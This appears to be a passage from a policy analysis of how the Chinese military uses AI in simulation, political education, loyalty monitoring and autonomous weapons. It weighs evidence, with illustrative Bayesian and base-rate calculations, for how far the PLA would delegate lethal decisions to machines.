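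A simulation can give officers practice. A staff might plan the same landing fifty times against an opponent that doesn't follow a script, which is one remedy for "peace disease". The simulation's value depends on the numbers its designers put in. They can measure a missile's range at a test site, but they usually have to estimate how people behave under fire.

Suppose a battery fires at an enemy launcher and must then move before the enemy fires back. The crew packs up in 10 minutes in exercises, so the designers of a simulation enter that figure. In the simulation, the enemy's shells arrive after 15 minutes, so the battery always survives. In war, with wounded men and a blocked road, the crew needs 25 minutes and the shells destroy the battery. Running the simulation 10,000 times would make the staff more confident without revealing the mistake, because every run uses the same 10 minutes.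 A combat veteran might have questioned the figure at once.

Models of commanders have a similar weakness. The virtual commander that Jia and colleagues built imitates how experienced people decide, but a PLA model trained on PLA officers' decisions will learn mostly from exercises and may copy the habits that the "five incapables" describe. A program that learns by playing against itself can discover tactics that no officer taught it, but only ones that work under the simulation's rules. If those rules let every battery escape, for example, the program will learn to fire from exposed positions.

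The false reports that Lim and FPRI warn about are a separate danger, because a staff that had never fought could enter 10 minutes believing the figure was right.

### Learning from other people's wars

The PLA can correct some of these numbers by studying foreign wars, as it did when it rewrote its doctrine after watching the 1991 Gulf War. The war in Ukraine has produced years of evidence on how many drones an army loses and how jamming affects them. Kahn and colleagues also list command software that armies have used in war, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Lavender, and Chinese engineers can study what is public about them. China has also seen its own weapons used in combat, when Pakistan flew Chinese-built J-10C fighters with Chinese missiles against India in May 2025.

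Such evidence is most useful for learning about equipment. The designers could learn from it how soon shells usually arrive after a battery fires, and perhaps how long Ukrainian crews take to move, but not how long a Chinese crew would take or whether its commander would move without asking the Party committee first. Target recognition has a similar limit. A program trained on videos from Ukraine would learn to recognise Russian and Ukrainian vehicles, but the PLA would need it to recognise Taiwanese and American ones, under camouflage that their owners may not reveal until a war begins.

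## AI in political education and loyalty monitoring

The Party could keep its officers in their posts and use AI to teach them and watch them more closely. Chinese military writers call this "smart political work" (智慧政工). It includes tailored ideology lessons, chatbots for instructors, analysis of soldiers' moods and online behaviour, and help with vetting. Most of this is still only proposed, and the parts in use are the least ambitious.

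### Notebooks and networks

Political officers monitored soldiers' moods long before they had software for it. 科技日报 (2015), a Chinese science and technology newspaper, describes a guard company in the missile force whose political instructor couldn't get his men to talk to him. He bought notebooks for the eight squad leaders, who wrote about their soldiers every day and handed the notebooks in before lights out. The company's commander and instructor read them overnight. One entry mentioned a private who wanted to go home after his grandmother's road accident but had decided not to ask. The instructor telephoned the family that night and got him a week's leave.

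The notebooks helped that private, but a squad leader could just as easily have used one to report a soldier's complaint about the Party. Software that analysed soldiers' moods could also be used for both purposes.

The PLA also has much of the network that such software would need. It opened an internal political work network in 2005, according to 范 (2017), a Taiwanese officer, and later equipped propaganda vehicles to connect troops training in the field. Xi warned in 2014 that political work would fail the test of the times if it failed the test of the internet. *PLA's Political Works under the New Internet Media* (Chang and Fan, 2019) describes how the PLA then used its internal network for study, political education and Party-building. Such a network can record who logged in, what they read and how they scored.

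### Lessons and chatbots

At least one Rocket Force brigade uses an "intelligent learning platform" for political education. The PLA's news website reports that participation and pass rates have clearly risen since the platform went online. In September 2026, PLA Daily described an instructor using such a platform, apparently in the same brigade, right after a combat exercise. The platform randomly selected a question about achievements that show immediately and those that take years to appear. A platoon leader's answer included "success need not be mine", a phrase Xi often uses. The platform can record that he knows the right answer, but not whether he believes it. Randomly selected questions are also not tailored to the individual soldier.

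Other instructors use ordinary AI tools. 孟 and 孙 (2026), in *运用AI为教育授课赋能，让老传统在官兵心中“活起来”*, describe a former company commander in the 71st Group Army who became a political instructor. His first lesson on the company's history bored everyone. He then used AI to turn old photographs into a video of more than ten minutes that included a river battle. The soldiers watched closely until about halfway, when their attention began to drift, and one said afterwards that it was the same old content in a new form. The instructor cut the video, added details nobody had heard before and asked the class questions. Hearing that some of the dead had been 18, his own age, finally moved one young soldier. PLA Daily publishes such stories as models for other instructors, yet this one credits the improvement mainly to better content.

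Chatbots and other language-model tools for political officers are mostly still proposals. In June 2026, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology issued a call for papers for its second forum on technology in political work. The 33 suggested topics include training data, digital humans, AI agents and the "value alignment" of political-work models. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act as people intend, but in political work it presumably means keeping a model's answers in line with the Party's position, which can change quickly. If a soldier asked about Zhang Youxia, a chatbot trained on the newspapers of 2025 might describe him as a respected vice chairman, even though the Party expelled him for disloyalty a year later.

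Civilian academics have described the design in more detail. In *从“通用”到“垂直”*, 张国启 and 段港回 (2026) propose starting from a general language model, extracting the information it already contains about ideological education, adding new material and having experts evaluate the results. They prefer this to building a model from scratch because it needs less computing power. The PLA has suitable models to start from. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites procurement documents that show the PLA adopting models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The PLA experts it describes, however, want the models for command and intelligence.

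### Moods and vetting

Some civilian educators want software to detect what students think as well as what they know. China Agricultural University in Beijing published a proposal to use "affective computing", which infers emotions from signals such as facial expressions. The software would alert a teacher when a student showed "value deviation" or was tired of studying. These call for very different responses, but the software may not be able to distinguish them from camera images.

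A research institute in Hefei claimed in 2022 that its software could use Party members' facial expressions and brain waves to judge how well they had absorbed an ideological lesson. Foreign newspapers reported this as a loyalty test. But the institute was civilian, the trial reportedly involved only 43 people from its own research staff, and the institute withdrew the announcement after people mocked and criticised it online. It published no evidence that the software worked. The episode shows that somebody thought the Party would like such a product, but it is very weak evidence about the PLA. Proposals to read soldiers' emotions are much easier to find than evidence that a unit has tested the idea on its officers.

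The use of software is clearer in vetting. 中国军网 (2021), the PLA's news website, describes a recruitment platform in Guizhou province that matches young people with suitable military posts. It also keeps records of the qualifications, length of service and conduct of more than 20,000 people who work in recruitment, including the police who carry out political vetting. Doctors must enter every medical result under their own names, and the platform records any later change.

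The platform, as the website describes it, makes it harder for examiners to alter recruits' results for bribes, but it doesn't judge whether recruits are loyal. This is a modest use of data, but it addresses a weakness in Party control, since Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou sold promotions they were supposed to supervise. A similar record of changes to officers' files might have exposed some of those sales if someone outside the two men's control had been reading it.

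### Faces, gaits and deleted data

The PLA has also asked companies for more intrusive tools. In a CSET study of public procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, Probasco and colleagues found many for surveillance. In one, the PLA sought over 1,000 cameras, including wearable pinhole cameras, and more than 250 drones. Others were for systems that could recognise people in masks, or from the side of the face with up to 97 per cent accuracy, and some were for systems that could identify people by their gait.

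Most of these systems were for guarding bases. They would be installed alongside number-plate readers, fingerprint scanners and gates, and one would exchange information about visitors with the police. A camera that identifies a colonel at the gate could also help to show whom he meets, but nothing in the requests shows that this was the purpose. One system had to store at least five million faces, more than twice the number of people in the PLA, so its designers must have had outsiders in mind as well.

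The requests for digital surveillance come closer to monitoring loyalty. One was for a tool that could recover deleted information from phones, including cloud data from apps the owner had uninstalled. It would also search payment records for signs of gambling and look for "illegal" images. Another tool would screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their posts on popular Chinese apps, and check whether they gambled, played games or used VPNs, which can bypass China's internet controls.

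Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may be watching its own soldiers for insider threats, but they find it hard to tell whether the targets are PLA employees, civilians or others. Even if the targets are soldiers, the monitoring may not measure loyalty. An officer with gambling debts is a security risk because someone might buy secrets from him, but he may still be entirely loyal to the Party. The requests are therefore poor evidence of a system for measuring officers' loyalty, though they are good evidence that the PLA wants surveillance.

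### An illustration with two million people

A loyalty test that worked well by ordinary standards would still produce mostly false alarms. If 2,000 of the PLA's two million people were disloyal, and the test was right 95 per cent of the time about both the loyal and the disloyal, it would correctly flag 1,900 disloyal people and wrongly flag 99,900 loyal ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
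|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Loyal | 99,900 | 1,898,100 | 1,998,000 |
| Total | 101,800 | 1,898,200 | 2,000,000 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the people flagged are disloyal. If each case took a political officer a week to investigate, the work would occupy about 2,000 officers for a year. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one loyal person in a thousand for even half of those flagged to be disloyal.

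A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. Giving another 95 per cent test to everyone flagged would leave 1,805 disloyal people and 4,995 loyal ones under suspicion, so more than a quarter of the remaining suspects would be disloyal. But two tests often make the same mistake about the same person. 中国军网 (2020) describes a soldier in the 81st Group Army who kept failing his assessments, came last in every inspection and sat alone with his phone. His instructor thought he lacked ambition until he overheard the soldier telling his family that he was doing well. The soldier's mother had kidney failure, and the family could not afford her treatment. Software that tracked his scores, phone use and friendships could have flagged him on all three measures because of the same family problem.

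His case also suggests a better use for the test, which is deciding whom to talk to first. A soldier it flags is about 19 times as likely to be disloyal as the average soldier, so the flag is a reasonable basis for that decision. A false alarm that leads only to a conversation does little harm and may even help. It does more harm if the flag goes into the soldier's file and keeps him from being promoted.

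If disloyalty is more common among senior officers, a larger share of those the test flags would be disloyal. With 20 disloyal officers in a group of 200, the same test would flag 19 of them and 9 loyal colleagues, so about two thirds of the suspects would be disloyal. But engineers would have few examples to train it on, and those examples would be unreliable because the charges against purged generals mix disloyalty with other offences. These generals had also passed the Party's vetting, so software trained on their files might learn a profile of future traitors that closely resembles an exemplary officer.

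### Loyalty as a performance

The 95 per cent figure would also fall once soldiers knew what the test measured. A soldier who learns that the software counts hours of study can leave the lesson running while he sleeps, and one who learns that it scans his posts can praise the Party more often. The disloyal have the strongest reason to learn these tricks. If half of them escaped the test while the loyal behaved as before, only 1,000 of the 100,900 people flagged would be disloyal, or less than 1 per cent.

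Loyal people would also put on a show of loyalty, since they have careers to protect. The higher pass rates in the Rocket Force brigade could mean that soldiers understand the Party's ideas better or that they have learned how to pass, just as another brigade learned to expect its readiness alerts on Thursdays. The Party could keep its methods secret, but it would have to act on the results, and officers would notice who lost their posts and what they had been doing beforehand.

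Records of what people do are harder to fake than signs of what they think. A commander can pretend to enjoy a lecture more easily than he can pretend that his brigade moved when it stayed in barracks. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch officers who have disobeyed than to predict who will.

### Watched officers and delegation

Better monitoring could reduce the Party's need for machines that make decisions. Suppose the brigade commander uses the emergency exception to fire at the missile launcher as it drives off. If a system has recorded the drone video, the time and his calls, the Party committee can see afterwards that he had ninety seconds and a clear target. The record protects him, and the Party no longer has to rely on his word or his commissar's. It could give him more freedom, because it would find out if he abused it. In Feaver's model, this monitoring raises the chance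 of detection while leaving the decision with the officer.

If the software also scored the same commander's attitude from his messages and tone of voice, he would have even more reason to telephone the committee first or to follow the decision-support system's recommendation. A low score in his personnel file could affect him for years, and every decision he made alone could count against him, both in the score and with whoever read the software's reports. If he followed the system, it would gain influence over the decision although nobody had chosen to delegate it.

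Which effect is stronger would depend on how the Party used the records, and especially on whether a commander had ever seen them used to clear a colleague. After three years of purges, fear seems the more likely result. Monitoring would also do little to ease the Party's doubts about its officers' competence.

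## What would show that the PLA is willing to delegate lethal decisions

The PLA almost certainly has weapons that fire without a human approving each shot, so more evidence that it will delegate some firing decisions would add little. Outsiders know much less about which decisions it would delegate, against which targets and on whose authority.

### Weapons that already choose their targets

Chinese destroyers carry rapid-firing guns, the Type 730 and the later Type 1130, to shoot down missiles that get past the ship's other defences. Similar guns in other navies, such as the American Phalanx, can search, track and fire by themselves once the crew switches on the automatic mode. The Chinese guns very probably have one too, but the PLA doesn't publish who may switch it on.

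The S-300 air-defence batteries that China bought from Russia can receive targets from an automated command post, but we can't tell from this whether they ever fire without a human's consent.

China has also had a weapon that can find and attack targets by itself since the 1990s, when it bought the Harpy from Israel. The Harpy is a small drone that flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into the transmitter without anyone approving the individual attack. A Chinese manufacturer has since displayed a similar drone, the ASN-301.

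Someone searching for "AI weapons" could easily miss the Harpy, because it needs only a radio receiver and a list of signals to find targets. The PLA's official 2011 dictionary defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. In 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition.

These weapons attack missiles and radars, which are fairly easy to tell from everything else. A missile launcher at the edge of a wood is harder to identify because it can look like a lorry, and there may be people around it. Permission to use an automatic gun against missiles is therefore weak evidence that the PLA would let a munition choose between vehicles.

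### How much a piece of evidence can change the odds

Evidence helps to decide between two views only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. In symbols,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under view A ÷ chance under view B)

A PLA statement that humans make the final decision is very likely under both the reluctance view and the view that military need will decide, since the American military makes such statements too. If the two views start out equally likely, and the chance of such a statement is 90 per cent under the first and 85 per cent under the second, the statement raises the odds of the reluctance view from 1 to about 1.06 and its probability from 50 per cent to 51.4 per cent.

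A regulation that forbade a ship's captain to switch on the automatic guns without the commissar's consent would support the reluctance view. The chance of such a rule might be 40 per cent if that view is right, but only 5 per cent if military need is the explanation, because getting consent would take time and add nothing to the ship's defence. Finding the rule would then move even odds to 8 to 1 in favour of the reluctance view, a probability of 89 per cent. An exercise in which drones chose and attacked moving vehicles after losing contact with their operators could shift the odds as far the other way.

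It would take about 36 independent official statements to carry as much weight as that one regulation, and PLA statements aren't independent, because their writers repeat an approved formula. Lim found 153 articles asserting the commander's authority in 2025. Counting them as 153 separate pieces of evidence would give odds of more than 6,000 to 1, but after the first few, each additional article is about equally likely under either view and adds almost nothing.

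Because the PLA is secretive, not seeing the regulation is only weak evidence against the reluctance view. If the PLA would let outsiders see such a regulation only one time in ten, the chance of seeing it is 4 per cent under the reluctance view and 0.5 per cent under military need. Seeing it would still produce odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the reluctance view, but not seeing it lowers the probability of that view only from 50 per cent to about 49.

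All these percentages are invented, and people with different views would choose different ones. The method is still useful because it makes them say beforehand what they expect.

### Eight indicators

The table shows what to expect under each view. The view that obedient machines would not solve the Party's problem has no column, because it is mainly about whether delegation would work. Someone who holds that view would expect tighter checks on engineers and operators, and would watch most closely for accidents.

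| Indicator | Reluctance view | Substitution view | Military need | Latest reading | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may switch on autonomous modes | Commissar or committee must agree | A high headquarters decides | The commander on the spot decides | No known public rule | The rule may be secret, or crews may ignore it |
| Drones attacking without a data link | Rare | Common, within limits set from above | Common where the enemy can jam | Armed robots in a 2026 landing exercise, with the method of control unclear | Remote control looks the same on film |
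| Weapons without a means of recall | Avoided | Accepted if the centre sets the limits | Accepted where links will fail | Unconfirmed, though China's stated standard is that humans can suspend a weapon at any time | Nobody can recall a shell either |
| Political officers in unmanned units | They help to decide on launches | They watch operators for the centre | They do the same work as elsewhere | A larger part in front-line training generally (2025) | A post on the roster may carry no authority |
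| Officer education | Approving each strike | Carrying out centrally produced plans | Setting limits and supervising | A 2026 course proposal leaves the final decision to humans | Teachers may repeat a required formula |
| Procurement terms | Human approval before firing | Control from higher headquarters | Operation under jamming | Mostly software that finds targets or advises (requests from 2023–24) | Weapons contracts are classified |
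| China's definition at the United Nations | A broad ban | A narrow ban | A narrow ban | Five traits, unchanged through 2025 | Diplomats are also trying to restrain rivals |
| Handling of accidents | Punish the commander and restrict the mode | Punish operators and centralise control | Repair the software and resume | No known public case | A quiet repair looks like no accident |

Several rows distinguish the reluctance view from the other two, but not those two from each other. The substitution view and military need both predict drones that attack without a communications link. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know whether a brigade or a distant headquarters had set the drones' limits.

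### Xi's instruction and a course for engineers

On 30 July 2026 Xi told the Politburo that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system" (智能化军事体系), according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also called for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions and demanded that the Party keep its absolute leadership over the armed forces.

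Xi evidently sees no conflict between the two aims, but he does not say in the speech who approves a strike. People who expect the PLA to be reluctant to delegate can quote the passage on Party leadership, and people who think military need will decide can quote his remark that combat capability is the ultimate test. His call for better supervision of major projects, to keep them free of corruption, also fits the view that machines bring their own control problems. The speech is weak evidence for any of these views because everyone could have predicted it.

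Translation can make Xi's speech seem like stronger evidence that the PLA is willing to delegate. Xinhua's Chinese version puts political control before technology and includes a line about ensuring that the gun always obeys the Party. The English version puts combat capability and technology first and doesn't mention the gun. *建軍99年 習近平推進AI智能軍事體系 加強無人技術作戰應用*, an article in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper published in the United States, describes Xi as "speeding up" the intelligent system, although both Xinhua versions describe him as building it "gradually". Xi had called for speeding up intelligentization in 2017, so "gradually" might reflect some caution about the technology, or just the style of whoever drafted the speech.

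A proposal from the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main technical university, has more practical detail. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong describes the plan, which a research group at the university published in a Chinese defence industry journal in July 2026. Since 2022 the university has taught a course on AI theory and practice to graduate engineering students who specialise in other subjects. The group thinks the course is too far removed from combat and wants to rebuild all of it around a battle fought by unmanned systems.

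Students would learn each AI technique through a step in finding and destroying a target. They might train a simulated team of drones to surround a valuable target, or study reasoning under uncertainty by diagnosing a fault in an unmanned vehicle. On an online platform, they could design a map, choose the forces, assign missions and set AI programs against each other. The group insists that AI only supports decisions, and that humans keep command and make the final press of the button. Classes would also discuss the legal and ethical limits of autonomous weapons, and weaknesses such as biased data and vulnerability to cyber attacks.

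By the calculation above, the sentence about the button barely matters, because a course proposal at a university directly under the CMC would probably include it whichever view is right. The exercises are a little more informative. A student who trains drones to surround a target is practising how to set a goal and let machines work out the movements. An army needs that skill if it means to delegate, but engineers also need it to build a system in which a human approves every shot. The course is also still a proposal, and its students would be engineers, not brigade commanders.

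The way an officers' academy grades its exams would be better evidence than the principles in its textbooks. The academy would be teaching delegation if it marked students down for checking a drone's target when they could have trusted the machine, and restraint if it marked them down for letting the drone attack by itself when they had time to check.

### Exercises and the missing link

The arms maker Norinco advertised its strike system at Zhuhai as leaving only the commands to fire to people, and the system has also taken part in a PLA exercise. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes how it sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, planned strikes, passed firing information to the units involved, and then carried out follow-up strikes. The article does not specify whether each follow-up strike needed a new command.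 If one command covered all the strikes, the person who gave it approved the later ones without knowing exactly what they would hit.

In the summer of 2026, state television showed four-legged robots, known as "wolves", carrying rockets in a landing exercise. World Journal reports that they gave covering fire and worked alongside drones, unmanned boats and troops, and that a command system can coordinate them as a group. A viewer can't tell whether the robots made any decisions themselves, because an operator behind the beach might have aimed and fired every rocket. Kania warns that a machine's degree of autonomy is hard to judge from its appearance.

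In a more informative exercise, the organisers would cut the link after launch, move the targets so that the drones couldn't fly to stored coordinates, and mix in vehicles that the drones were supposed to leave alone. Drones that still hit the right vehicles would have chosen them without help. An outsider would probably need radio intercepts as well as pictures to confirm this, and even then a successful trial would show only that the PLA was exploring the option.

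The lack of a recall button is similarly ambiguous evidence. A gunner can't recall a shell, but he has already decided where it will land, so recall matters only when the weapon has yet to choose its target. One missile may also offer several modes. Kania quotes a senior Chinese missile designer who expected commanders to be able to control future cruise missiles in real time, fire them and forget them, or give them more tasks in flight. Such a missile's design would show which decisions the PLA could delegate, but an analyst would need the orders for a particular launch to know whether it had delegated them.

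### China's five traits at the United Nations

China has taken a position on autonomous weapons in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it proposes to ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has all of these traits:

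- It carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

Hardly any useful weapon would meet this description. As Kania points out, no military seems to want a weapon that its operators can never stop, and one that killed regardless of target would already break the laws of war. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a commentary published by West Point, argues that requiring all five traits together leaves plenty of room for weapons that humans merely supervise. It reports that China kept this threshold through the 2025 talks. A general working paper China (2025) submitted that November offered no new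 definition.

The circling munition shows how much China's definition of an unacceptable weapon permits. The munition is lethal, and once the enemy has jammed its link, no human can intervene or stop it. China still would not count it as unacceptable, because it attacks only vehicles that match its description of a launcher and does not learn in flight.

A munition that has lost its communications link isn't clearly acceptable either. China wants acceptable weapons to be "always under human control", and humans must be able to suspend them "at any time", but nobody can suspend a munition that no longer receives signals. The Chinese paper doesn't address weapons that fall between the two categories, and it lets each country choose how to regulate acceptable ones. It would be far more useful for Chinese diplomats to explain what should happen when the link fails than to repeat the five traits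 of unacceptable weapons.

In September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained that the description covers a system that picks its own targets from a category, rather than one sent against targets the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A munition sent to find any launcher in a valley would therefore seem to be covered, while one sent against a battery that a drone had just found might not be.

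At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China welcomed the group's report. It had accepted a description much wider than its own, but doing so committed it to little, since the description bans nothing and the group left open whether any future agreement would be binding.

China's votes are no more revealing. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that China supports negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". A year later, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, while the United States, Russia and three others voted against it. China was one of nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The article quotes a French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde,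 on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A government that meant to delegate lethal decisions widely would have reason to abstain, but so would one that hadn't decided.

The talks may produce better evidence soon. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. If China pressed for a rule that humans must be able to suspend every autonomous weapon at any time, including under jamming, it would be giving up something its own forces might want. China is more likely to do this if the reluctance view is right than if one of the others is. But it might also press for such a rule because it expected better communications than its enemies near its own coast.

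### Rules, contracts and accidents

The PLA is least likely to publish the documents that would be most useful as evidence. China has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges it to check whether new weapons are lawful, but according to the Lieber Institute commentary, it reveals very little about these reviews. Kania found no public policy on how the PLA tests autonomous weapons. Outsiders might still learn something from a leaked manual or a trial of an officer who had misused an automatic mode.

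A contract could be almost as good evidence if it specified what a munition must do when it loses its link. A requirement to attack would be much stronger evidence of delegation than an order for ten thousand drones. A requirement that a theatre headquarters first enter a code would suggest that the centre wanted to keep the decision from the brigade. The public requests that CSET studied are little help because they include no major weapons. A supplier may also build in a mode that the PLA never intends to use.

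Political officers' duties before a launch would show whether they help control the weapon, for example by voting on the area in which a munition may attack, or control only its operators, for example by checking them for gambling debts. Tang's case studies of front-line training don't settle which they would do in a drone unit.

An accident would force the PLA to decide who was to blame. If an autonomous munition destroyed a PLA truck in an exercise, investigators might punish the brigade commander for launching it, the Party committee for approving too large an area, or the supplier for poor software. The verdict would show other officers how much they risked by delegating.

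The PLA would probably try to keep the accident secret. When a submarine sank at Wuhan in 2024, Beijing didn't announce it, and the sinking became public through satellite pictures and American officials. A destroyed truck would be much easier to hide. Outsiders might notice only that a weapon had disappeared from exercises for a year and then returned with an extra antenna.
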